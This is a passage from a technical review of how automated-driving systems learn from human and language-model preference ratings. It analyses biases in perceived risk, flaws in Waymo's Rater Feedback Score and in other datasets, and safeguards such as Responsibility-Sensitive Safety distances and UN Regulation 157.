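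To learn how perceived risk rose and fell within each clip, the researchers fitted a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly after each scripted action, such as the start of braking. They based the curve's shape on continuous ratings that people had given similar events in a simulator. For nine simulator events they had set aside, the curves differed from the continuous ratings by about 0.29 points on average.

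They then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the cars' movements and calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. Perceived risk was higher when the car needed to brake harder to avoid a collision, when other vehicles were closer and when speeds were higher. The importance of these cues changed during an event. At medium levels of risk, cues of immediate conflict, such as required braking and closing speed, accounted for 43% of the prediction while risk was steady and 58% while it was rising. As risk fell, distance and the car's own speed became more important again.

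A reward model with a fixed weight for each feature, like those in the early simulator studies, cannot reproduce this change. It would penalize a short gap equally whether the gap was closing or opening, unless the engineer added features to distinguish the two. However, the percentages describe how the network makes predictions, and people may attend to other cues that change at the same time.

If raters respond most strongly when a conflict is developing, their comparisons may contain plenty of information about late braking but much less about steady following. This fits the headway threshold, above which drivers reported almost no change in risk. It also suggests that crowds of lay raters, like experts, would be most useful for judging clips in which a conflict is developing.

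### One score for a whole clip

A single score also doesn't show how long the danger lasted. He et al. describe two clips with similar estimated peak risk, 5.41 and 5.11. In the first, the car follows another closely throughout, and the average risk is also 5.41. In the second, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the danger soon passes, so the average is only 2.78.

Following closely exposes a car to the risk of a crash at every moment, because the vehicle ahead could brake at any time. Ten minutes of close following would fill 100 six-second clips. A planner that penalised only the worst moment would treat those ten minutes as no more dangerous than the first six seconds, so dropping back after that would not reduce its penalty.

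The researchers connect their result to earlier findings that people who look back on an experience give too little weight to its length. Their data cannot test this because they told participants to rate the most dangerous moment, so participants may have noticed the duration and just followed the instructions. An engineer can avoid the problem by adding a penalty for each second of close following and by telling raters whether to judge the worst moment or the whole drive.

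### Do the ratings match objective risk?

Even very accurate predictions of perceived risk show only that people react to traffic consistently. A neural network by He and colleagues predicted perceived-risk curves with an average error of 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two physics-based models. But all three were models of perceived risk, so the comparison does not show whether people judged the risk correctly.

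Huang and colleagues drew their 113 clips from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving. They built known human limits into their model, which predicted their drivers' ratings with 88% accuracy. The model gives the greatest weight to vehicles and pedestrians within 30 degrees of straight ahead, and much less to those at the side, where a driver would have to turn to look. A planner that used the model's score as its measure of danger would give less weight to a cyclist beside the car than to one in front, although its sensors might detect both equally well.

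The scripted Delft events would suit a comparison between people's danger ratings and simulated crash rates, because the researchers know every vehicle's position and speed. They could simulate each event thousands of times, varying how hard the other cars brake and how quickly the automated car responds, and check whether the events people rated most dangerous ended in the most crashes.

A rating of 5 out of 10 does not correspond to a fixed probability, so the existing ratings could show only whether people ranked the events correctly, not the size of b.

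### Choices when the odds are visible

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), the economists Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl avoided much of the misperception by showing people the risks. They had 1,807 people in Germany move an automated car left or right between two other road users, while coloured bars showed how the chance of hitting each one changed. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

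Suppose the automated car is empty, with five people in the car on its left and one in the car on its right. If it stays in the middle, its chance of hitting each car might be 1 in a million. Assuming a collision kills everyone in the other car, that makes 2 collisions and 6 deaths per million trips. If the automated car moves to the right, the chance might halve on the left and double on the right, which makes 2.5 collisions but only 4.5 deaths per million trips. The better position therefore depends on whether someone wants to minimise collisions or deaths.

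On average, the participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, by about 2 of the slider's 99 steps for each extra passenger in the other vehicle. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the automated car themselves, even though moving the car away from the middle raised their own chance of dying.

Krügel and Uhl also checked whether people had misread the risks. They invited some participants back and asked where a collision was least likely, and 92% of 108 people correctly answered that it was in the middle. Most of the participants who moved the car had therefore probably chosen to accept more collisions in exchange for fewer deaths. Ordinary comparisons of driving clips cannot distinguish a mistake from such a choice, because the clips do not show the odds.

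*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared the preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences hardly differed between countries, and the vast majority of people in each one weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of only minimising the probability. No country's participants gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability justified.

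These results support defining objective risk as probability weighted by severity, because people choose something close to this when they can see both. Raters in different countries may also disagree more about how capable an automated car is than about how bad a crash would be. The evidence here is only suggestive, because the poll on feeling safe and the experiments on risk used very different questions.

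Some philosophers object to using such answers at all. Krügel (2024) summarises their arguments in a dissertation also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*: most participants have little experience with automated cars, simplified scenes leave out much of what matters on a road, and a popular preference may still be morally wrong. Lack of experience is the most practical concern for reward learning, because the video experiment suggests that even a few minutes of experience can change people's answers. Krügel replies that the people who bear the risks of traffic should have a say in how a car distributes them.

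Moving the car sideways in the slider task did not delay anyone, so the answers show how people compare one crash with another but not how much time they would give up to prevent one. In the car-following example, that amount of time is C divided by a, and it determines the right headway. Researchers could measure it with a similar slider for following distance that shows the chance of a crash and the arrival time at each setting. They would also have to check that people understood the numbers, because a chance of 1 in a million is much harder to grasp than the length of a coloured bar.

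## Preference datasets and the driving systems trained on them

The main preference datasets published for driving since 2025 contain few comparisons by lay raters. Trained staff, a single researcher or a language model judged the driving instead. Using these judges should remove some of the errors ordinary drivers make, but it introduces others. None of the projects below checked its labels against crashes or near-crashes.

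*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's dataset of the same name. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a system built by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities. For *DriveJudge* (2026), Sun, Xie and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia collected verdicts on whether recorded driving was reasonable. *DriveCritic* and *VL-DPO* got some or all of their labels from language models that can process images.

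| Project | Who judged | What they judged | How safety was weighed against delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Trained raters | Three 5-second trajectories per scene | 2 points for a safety fault, 1 for needless braking or inefficiency |
| TrajHF | Annotators, guided by records of drivers taking over from the system | Recorded driving | No price: the reward was closeness to "aggressive" driving |
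| *DriveCritic* | One researcher for the test pairs, a fixed rule and GPT-5 for the training pairs | Two 4-second trajectories per scene | Left to judgment, between trajectories that both passed the safety rules |
| *VL-DPO* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Twelve 5-second trajectories per scene | Left to the model |
| DriveJudge | Human annotators | Recorded driving that scored badly on fixed rules | One verdict: reasonable or not |

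### What Waymo's raters saw

WOD-E2E contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road. Such situations make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. Waymo has published ratings for the 479 validation recordings but hides those for the 1,505 test recordings so that it can use them to compare planners.

The rater first finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the rater picks three. One must show good driving, and the other two should be different and may be worse.

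The raters see camera images, a map and the marked positions of all other road users. They can step forward in time to check how each trajectory fits with what the other road users did next. This should prevent some perceptual errors. From the driver's seat, people underestimate the time to collision when it is long, but a rater stepping through the recording only has to see whether two paths meet. The scenes also suit trained raters, because most contain a developing hazard.

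Seeing what happened next can also mislead raters. If a child at the kerb stays there in the recording, a rater who judges only by the result will prefer passing at full speed to slowing down. Recorded road users also cannot react to a trajectory that the car never drove. If another driver slowed to let Waymo's car in, the rater sees that driver slow down whichever trajectory is being judged, so a more forceful merge can look safer than it would have been.

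Xu and colleagues do not report how often two raters agreed.

### Two efficiency faults for one safety fault

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, such as hesitating. The deductions add up, and raters may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults at once.

Before raters use any such discretion, one safety fault lowers the score as much as two efficiency faults. A trajectory that narrowly misses a cyclist but has no other fault scores 8, as does one that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. Both are above 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. The published rules let raters be harsher, and they may have been much harsher in practice, especially about collisions, which usually involve more than one fault.

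This trade-off matters most when it is uncertain whether a hazard is real. Suppose a planner estimates a probability q that a child will step out. If it brakes and the child stays put, it loses 1 point for needless braking. If it doesn't brake and the child steps out, it loses 2 points for safety. To maximise its expected score, it should brake only if 2q is greater than 1 − q, which means q is above one third. If failing to brake also counts as a fault of reaction time, the threshold falls to one fifth, but few parents would accept either threshold.

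This can happen even if no rater misjudges a risk. In the notation of the car-following example, the scoring rules can set C, the cost of a crash, far too low even when b is exactly right.

Engineers have also set odd penalties without using raters. Bench2Drive, a simulation test for planners, multiplies a car's score by a penalty factor for each infraction. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 each for running a red light, driving too slowly and exceeding a scenario's time limit. A car that drives too slowly and also exceeds the time limit keeps 49% of its score, while a car that hits a pedestrian keeps 50%.

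### The Rater Feedback Score

A planner will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needs a way to score the others. Its Rater Feedback Score compares the planner's position with each rated trajectory after 3 and 5 seconds. Within a certain tolerance, the planner receives the rated trajectory's full score. Outside it, the planner receives

s·0.1^(m − 1)

Here, s is the rater's score. To get m, Waymo divides the planner's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated trajectory by their separate tolerances and takes the larger ratio. At each time, the planner gets the highest of its three results. Waymo then averages the results for the two times and raises any score below 4 to 4.

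At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerance is 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 m lengthwise and 1.8 m sideways after 5 seconds. Below that speed, the tolerances shrink as the car slows, down to half at walking pace.

These tolerances are large compared with the differences in following distance that affect crash risk. Suppose a trajectory rated 10 follows another car at 11 m/s with a headway of 2.0 seconds, a gap of 22 m. A planner that ends up 7.2 m further forward has a gap of 14.8 m, or about 1.35 seconds at the same speed, and can still score 10. In the car-following example with k = 2, the shorter headway makes a crash 3.7 times as likely. A planner trained on this score would learn little about headway even if every rater judged it perfectly.

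The score is also the same whether a car is 7 m too far forward or 7 m too far back, although only the first error puts it closer to the car ahead.

Because of the floor of 4, a planner that copies a trajectory rated 1 still scores 4. A planner also scores 4 if its distance from a trajectory rated 10 is about 1.4 times the tolerance at both times, unless another rated trajectory gives it a higher score. At 40 km/h, this could mean being only 10 m behind the trajectory rated 10 after 5 seconds. A system trained on the score therefore gains nothing by replacing a terrible manoeuvre with a poor one, and it can lose 6 points for harmless caution.

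Researchers disagree about how well the score measures safety. *FROST-Drive* (2026) describes it as strongly emphasising safety because it falls so steeply outside the tolerance. But the fall penalises distance from a rated trajectory, and moving away from that trajectory is dangerous only in some directions.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) gives examples of planners that earned a perfect 10 while adding a threat of collision. In one, the recorded driver waited at an intersection for the full five seconds. Raters had given a 10 to a trajectory that crept into the intersection, and the planner did the same, although vehicles were crossing. In another, a planner headed for the edge of the road on a sharp bend but still scored 10 because it stayed close enough to a good trajectory. These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common such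 failures are. The first still matters because the rating itself was wrong, so requiring planners to stay closer to the rated trajectory would not correct it.

Xu and colleagues tested the score by changing a planner in ways that should improve its planning. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained the planner on the new dataset, to 7.30 when they added cameras, and to 7.39 when they let it sample several answers. This suggests that the score rises with better planning in general. Testing whether it measures safety would require comparing it with collisions, for example by simulating high- and low-scoring planners in the same traffic.

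### Planners trained on the score

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the score directly as a reward. Their planner is a 3-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and writes out the car's future positions. They first trained it to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo's data. They then had it generate eight trajectories for each rated scene, scored each one, and made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. This second stage used fewer than 500 rated scenes.

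On the hidden test scenes, the second stage raised the score from 7.91 to 7.99, the top score in Waymo's 2025 challenge. A planner would gain about the same 0.08 by avoiding one 2-point fault in every 25 scenes. Poutine therefore learned most of its driving by imitating drivers, and the ratings adjusted it only slightly. If Waymo's raters share some misjudgement, it probably has little effect on this planner, though a reward used for longer or with more scenes could have more influence.

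Before training on any ratings, Poutine scored 8.12 out of 10 on the validation scenes, where Waymo's recorded driving scored 8.13. That is surprisingly low for real driving. Some of the recorded driving may have been poor, but acceptable driving also loses points when it is far from all three rated trajectories. Once a planner matches the recorded driving's score, a higher score could mean that it drives better than the recorded driver or only that it has learned which trajectories raters tend to choose.

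Scores have risen slowly since. The best published result on the hidden test is now 8.135, up from 8.079, reported in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The system uses an existing planner, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before choosing a trajectory. Seo and Joa left the planner unchanged and trained a small controller to decide how strongly the reasoning should influence the trajectory. On 358 validation scenes held out of training, the planner scored 8.24 without the controller and 8.30 with it, so here too the ratings contributed only a small part of the result.

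Seo and Joa also counted collisions in a simulator, where the planner caused 13 in 300 scenes without a controller and 7 with one. The difference could be due to chance. They also trained the controller to stay close to recorded driving rather than to raise rater scores, so the result does not show that a higher Rater Feedback Score means fewer collisions.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating all scores of this kind as secondary evidence. The scene plays out the same way whatever the planner does, so these scores cannot show whether small errors build up or whether the car can recover from a mistake.

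### A human verdict that overrules a safety rule

Nvidia's DriveJudge shows more directly how a rater's misjudgement could enter a system. Sun and colleagues began with fixed rules that score a trajectory from 0 to 1 on collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort and three kinds of lane and road compliance. Such rules can be too rigid. They penalise, for example, a driver who crosses the centre line to get around a stopped truck.

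The researchers therefore looked for recordings in which human drivers had scored badly and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. They obtained 33,577 two-second samples, and the annotators judged 15.3% of them to be failures. They then trained a model to decide which rules apply in a given scene. In simplified form, the final score is

S = Σ(g·w·s)/Σ(g·w)

where s is the score on one rule, w is the weight of that rule, and g is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not. In the full version, three of the rules, including the one on collisions, multiply the result instead of entering the average.

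To produce training labels for g, Sun and colleagues assumed that a rule was irrelevant in a scene if people called the drive reasonable even though it scored badly on that rule. They set g to 0 in those cases for lane keeping, time to collision and even collisions.

Suppose a driver cuts in with very little time to collision, no crash follows, and the annotator sees no problem. If the drive scores 0 on time to collision and 1 on everything else, and the four rules in the average have equal weights, its score is 0.75. With the time-to-collision rule switched off, the score becomes 1. The model also learns that this rule does not apply to similar scenes, so it may fail to penalize the same danger in other drives.

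The annotator may well be right. A simple time-to-collision rule can raise false alarms, for instance about a car that is about to turn off the road. Sun and colleagues also instruct the model to treat the collision and time-to-collision rules as critical whenever other road users are visible, which may counteract some of the labels. But they chose the cut-off for each rule to maximize agreement with the annotators, which reached 93.8%. If the annotators shared a tolerance for short gaps, this procedure would treat that tolerance as accurate.

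DriveJudge agrees with people much better than the fixed rules do. Given a random pair of drives, one reasonable and one unreasonable, it scores the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the rules. Sun and colleagues suggest training a planner on it but have not yet done so. Before anyone does, it would be worth simulating the drives in which a human verdict switched off a safety rule, slightly varying the behavior of other road users, to see how many end in a crash.

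### Labels made by language models

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers have started to replace them. *DriveCritic* contains 5,730 pairs, each with the trajectory a human driver took and an alternative. The pairs focus on two dilemmas: whether to leave the centre of the lane to keep moving, and how much progress to make. One author, who had more than five years of research experience in automated driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs.

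For 2,626 of the training pairs, the researchers assumed that the human driver's trajectory was better, because the author had preferred it in 91.7% of similar test pairs. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, using instructions based on the author's guidelines. Its labels matched the author's on 82% of the test pairs. If these rates hold for the training pairs, the author would have disagreed with about 570 of the 4,564 training labels, or 12%.

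Sun and colleagues' own labels are also uncertain. They acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. They had already discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous, but when they rechecked the test pairs, they removed another 304, about a quarter, because neither trajectory was clearly better. A common case was one car creeping forward and another standing still. That difference can be trivial, but it is also what separates the waiting driver from the planner in the intersection example above.

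*VL-DPO* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to create its preference pairs. The researchers showed the model camera images and overhead drawings of 12 possible trajectories, had it describe the scene and its hazards step by step, and asked it to choose the best one. They then paired its choice with each of the other 11. For a planner that had already learned to imitate the trajectories human raters scored highest, training on Gemini's pairs raised the Rater Feedback Score from 7.84 to 8.16, while training on pairs from the human ratings raised it only to 8.01. However, the planner trained on human ratings stayed closer to the best human-rated trajectory, with an average error of 2.67 m, compared with 2.88 m for the one trained on Gemini's pairs.

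The researchers suggest that Gemini did better because it supplied 11 pairs per scene, while the human ratings supplied at most 3 and can be noisy. But all 11 pairs depend on a single choice, so if Gemini picks a trajectory that is too bold, every pair trains the planner to prefer it.

In the paper's main example, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road illegally. The earlier planners held back, while the one trained on Gemini's choices drove on. The paper describes this as more efficient and human-like. It may also have been safe, but the score cannot show whether it was.

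Such models could inherit human errors in at least two ways. First, they learn from human writing, in which people describe ordinary headways as safe, though the same writing also contains the two-second rule. Second, researchers write the models' instructions and select models by how well they agree with people. GPT-5's 82%, for example, measures how well it reproduced one author's preferences, including any mistakes.

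The models also make their own errors. When the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories, the trained *DriveCritic* model changed its answer in 18% of pairs. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an untrained model that scored driving directly from images distinguished reasonable from unreasonable driving no better than chance. They attribute much of the problem to poor judgement of distances. A model that cannot distinguish a gap of 15 m from one of 22 m may have no consistent bias about headway.

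None of these papers tests whether the labels contain the errors that traffic researchers have measured in drivers, and no one else seems to have published such a test. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by asking lay drivers and several language models to estimate the crash risk in the same clips, which would give a value of b for each. If the models' errors were smaller or went in the opposite direction, their labels could help correct human ones.

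### Assertive driving as the goal

Some developers want a car to drive less cautiously. In TrajHF, Li and colleagues aimed to fit a planner to different driving styles, and they tested the style they call "aggressive". To find scenes where style matters, they used records of drivers taking over from the automated system, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They then collected 4,489 clips of aggressive driving and rewarded the planner for staying close to the recorded trajectories. Human judgement enters through the choice of which recordings to imitate. Despite the paper's title, the reward contains no comparisons between trajectories.

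A takeover is better evidence than a rating in one way, because the driver is on a real road and bears the consequences. But drivers who take over because the car leaves "too much" room are relying on the same sense of a safe gap that led drivers in Taieb-Maimon and Shinar's experiment to follow at 0.7 seconds. A company that treats each of these takeovers as a fault in the car will shorten the car's following gaps to what these drivers prefer.

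Five professional annotators compared the planner before and after this training in 199 scenes, chosen by Li and colleagues, in which the original planner was far from the intended style. The annotators judged the retrained planner to be at least as close to that style as the original 75% of the time. In one scene, vulnerable road users and a parked vehicle were in the car's lane, and another vehicle was approaching in the opposite lane. The original planner stayed behind the road users, whereas the retrained one passed them in the opposite lane.

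The annotators judged style, not safety. Li and colleagues say that their system preserves safety constraints, and they cite a very high score on a public benchmark whose metrics include collisions and time to collision. But they obtained that score with a model that was not trained on Li Auto's data, so it does not measure the safety of the aggressive version.

Cars on sale already offer such styles. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company calls Full Self-Driving, let drivers choose a "Chill", "Average" or "Assertive" profile. With the assertive profile, the car kept a shorter following distance and changed lanes more often. These profiles show what a manufacturer may offer when customers dislike waiting, and how a regulator responds, but they are not evidence about preference learning because Tesla's engineers may have written the behaviours by hand.

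In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because their software let them roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) when it detected no other road users nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature and removed it with a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, did not wait for crash data before objecting that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars for several faults, including entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely.

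Many drivers roll through stop signs, and lay raters might well prefer a clip of a car that does so at an empty junction to one of a car that stops fully. Waymo's rules for raters would deduct 2 points for breaking the law, so the full stop should score higher in that dataset.

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile for its driving software called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its other profiles. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla about the profile. The same month, the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the software in use, including 14 crashes. These counts cannot show whether assertive profiles are more dangerous, because they do not include the distance driven with each profile. Even crash rates for each profile would be hard to compare, since drivers who choose "Mad Max" may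 supervise the car differently from drivers who choose "Chill".

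## Combining lay comparisons with expert limits and crash outcomes

Lay comparisons that contain shared errors can still be useful if something else controls the parts of driving that people misjudge. In the car-following example, raters who perceive a quarter of the real risk teach a car to keep a headway of 1.31 seconds when 2.0 seconds would be best. An engineer who suspects this can forbid short headways, take the risk estimates from another source or adjust the raters' answers. Each of these fixes depends on numbers that someone has to choose or measure and that could also be wrong.

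### A minimum distance

The simplest safeguard is a minimum following distance. The planner discards every manoeuvre that would bring the car closer than this and picks the highest-scoring one that remains, so no number of comparisons can make the car follow more closely than the minimum.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived such a distance at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. For one car following another, they consider what happens if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The follower needs time to respond and may be accelerating until it does. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car ahead. To stop without hitting that car, the follower needs a gap of at least

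d = v₁·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v₁ + A·ρ)²/(2·B₁) − v₂²/(2·B₂)

Here, v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the follower's response time. A is the follower's maximum acceleration during that time, B₁ is its minimum braking rate afterward, and B₂ is the maximum braking rate of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the follower brakes at 5 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The four terms are then 15, 0.25, 96.1 and 56.25 m, which gives a minimum gap of 55.1 m, or a headway of 1.84 seconds.

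If the gap becomes shorter than this, the follower has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at B₁ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the model and treats same-direction and oncoming traffic separately.

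The opposite-direction formula is useful for overtaking. Suppose a car overtaking a tractor meets an oncoming car, both at 25 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the overtaking car can brake at 5 m/s² and the oncoming one at 3 m/s², the formula requires a gap of at least 206 m between them. An engineer can check this distance in any clip, even one that looks safe to a rater.

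In the car-following example, the limit would lengthen the biased raters' headway from 1.31 to 1.84 seconds. A crash would then be 1.4 times as likely as at the best headway, instead of four times, and the loss in true value would fall from 0.81 to 0.03. A minimum distance would not correct excessive caution, so raters who perceive four times the real risk would still make the car follow at 2.69 seconds.

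### Who chooses the braking figures

Since the biased raters want a shorter gap than the limit allows, the planner would keep the car exactly at the limit. Their comparisons would then have no effect on headway, and whoever chose the braking figures would effectively have set it. At 30 m/s, small changes in those figures change the headway a great deal.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Headway |
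|---|---|---|
| None | 55 m | 1.84 s |
| Car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 36 m | 1.21 s |
| Follower can brake at 7 m/s² | 28 m | 0.92 s |
| Response time is 1.5 s | 100 m | 3.33 s |
| Slippery road: follower brakes at 3 m/s², car ahead at no more than 5 m/s² | 85 m | 2.85 s |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 111 m | 3.71 s |

Engineers can measure the following car's response time and braking ability, but they have to decide how hard the car ahead might reasonably brake. A higher figure covers more rare emergencies but slows traffic the rest of the time. At the extreme, the following car must treat every car ahead as if it were stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the figures.

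Letting experts set the limit is sensible because it affects everyone on the road, but their choice is still a judgement about how much delay to accept for more safety. It can also bring back the misjudgement of risk that the limit should prevent, since experts who follow other cars at a 1-second gap may consider 6 m/s² a generous allowance for how hard the car ahead could brake.

### The distances in UN Regulation 157

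Regulators have already set some of these distances. UN Regulation 157 covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. It came into force on 22 January 2021, and its treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version allowed these systems to drive at up to 60 km/h in one lane, mainly in traffic jams. The amended version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

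The amended text, published by the United Nations' regional commission for Europe (UNECE), gives a minimum time gap for each speed up to 60 km/h. The last column shows the results of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula, using the figures from the first worked example.

| Speed | Regulation 157, cars and vans | Regulation 157, buses and trucks | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
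| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 1.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 2.2 s | 1.2 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 2.4 s | 1.3 s |

At 50 km/h, a car under the regulation must leave a gap half a second longer than the median driver in Taieb-Maimon and Shinar's experiment found comfortable. With k = 2, the longer gap cuts the crash risk by a factor of 2.7. Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to the rules of the country where the car is driven, so it sets no common distance at the speeds where crashes do the most harm.

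The regulation is also more flexible than the basic formula. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity without braking harshly, unless there is an emergency. A car that had to brake at 5 m/s² after every cut-in would be unpleasant to ride in and might be hit from behind.

The rules for cut-ins contain an explicit judgement about which crashes to excuse. The system must avoid a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in m/s, and the vehicle has visibly been moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. If the vehicle is 10 m/s slower than the system, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. Below that, the rules don't require the system to avoid a crash. The figure of 12 depends on another judgement, an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s².

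### Rules that rank above preferences

Traffic law has rules for many dangers besides the one a distance limit covers. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, built a reward model that cannot score a rule-breaking drive above a rule-following one, regardless of which drive people prefer. In their example, people may prefer a car that rolls through a stop sign.

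They write each rule as a formula that gives a positive number if the car obeys it and a negative number if it doesn't. The number's size is the margin by which the car obeys or breaks the rule. They multiply each number by a positive weight, and when a drive must obey several rules at once, its score is the smallest weighted number. The comparisons determine only the weights, and a positive weight cannot change a number's sign, so every drive that follows the rules scores above zero and every drive that breaks one scores below it.

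Suppose the rules are to keep at least 55 m from the car ahead and to drive at no more than 30 m/s.

| Drive | Gap | Speed | Margins | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 m | 28 m/s | 5 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 75 m | 29 m/s | 20 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 m | 29 m/s | −5 and 1 | −5 | −0.5 |

If a rater prefers drive A, the method moves towards weights like the first pair, and if the rater prefers drive B, it moves towards weights like the second. Drive C ranks last with either pair, even if the rater would have liked it best.

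Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people in two simulated situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. It captured preferences about as well as existing methods, but without the unsafe choices those methods usually led to. Its safety is mathematically guaranteed, so the experiment mainly shows that the guarantee doesn't make the model much worse at learning preferences. The comparison also put the existing methods at a disadvantage, because participants compared only drives that obeyed the rules and so had no chance to reject one that broke them.

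In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) later fitted the weights using a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation, while keeping the guarantee. They tested the method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data.

The method works less well when every option breaks a rule. If a car can pass a stopped truck only by crossing the centre line or by driving too close to the truck, both options score below zero, and the weights determine which is less bad. But those weights came from people's preferences among safe drives, so they are a poor guide to which rule matters more in an emergency. An engineer would have to rank the rules separately.

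### Risks from data, trade-offs from people

Instead of limiting the effect of raters' risk estimates, an engineer can avoid using them. Crash records, near-crashes and simulation would supply the probability of a crash at each headway, and lay people would say only how much delay they would accept to reduce it. In the car-following example, the best headway is

h = ln(C·k·p0/a)/k

The values of k and p0 come from the data and C/a comes from people's choices, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a gap is safe. People can make choices of this kind, as they did with Krügel and Uhl's slider, which displayed collision risks as coloured bars.

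Good crash data for single manoeuvres are scarce, but some gaps in the data matter less than others. The earlier calculation from drivers' reaction times gave a crash risk 7 to 29 times as high at a headway of 1.31 seconds as at 2.0 seconds. If the risk at 2.0 seconds is the same as before, this range only moves the best headway from 2.12 to 2.18 seconds. An error in the overall level of risk matters more. If the engineer's estimate is four times too low at every headway, the car will follow at 1.31 seconds, the same as if it had learned from the biased raters. The advantage of the engineer's estimate is that other researchers can check it.

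For C, engineers could start from figures that governments already use. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every effect of driving in money, so that engineers can add them up without inventing weights. Governments price the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020.

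If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (a figure chosen for illustration), saving one minute is worth 33 cents. That would justify an added risk of death of at most about 1 in 35 million, roughly the risk of 2.6 miles of average human driving. A planner using these prices would reject most risky overtaking. But economists estimate the value of a statistical life largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, and those workers may have misjudged the danger.

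People can also misread a stated probability. If they overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory describes, they may ask for a headway of nearly 5 seconds, and the engineer will conclude that they place a very high value on avoiding crashes. Some people barely use the number. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay to reduce a health risk, and found that the answers depended too little on the size of the reduction. Two years later, they and Phaedra Corso found that answers about a car safety device became much more consistent when people saw the risk as an array of dots or on a logarithmic scale.

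Engineers can test for this by showing half of their survey participants risks that are four times as high at every headway. With k = 2, participants in that group who use the numbers should choose a headway 0.69 seconds longer. If both groups choose the same headway, their answers reflect habit and can't be used to estimate C.

### Correcting the raters' answers

An engineer who already has a large set of comparisons may want to correct them instead of collecting new data. Dividing the fitted weight on crash risk by b restores the right headway, but the engineer has to know b.

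In practice the engineer will be unsure of b. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.25, meaning the raters miss most of the risk, or 1, meaning they judge it perfectly.

| Value of b used for the correction | Headway if b is really 0.25 | Headway if b is really 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.31 s | 2.00 s | 0.40 |
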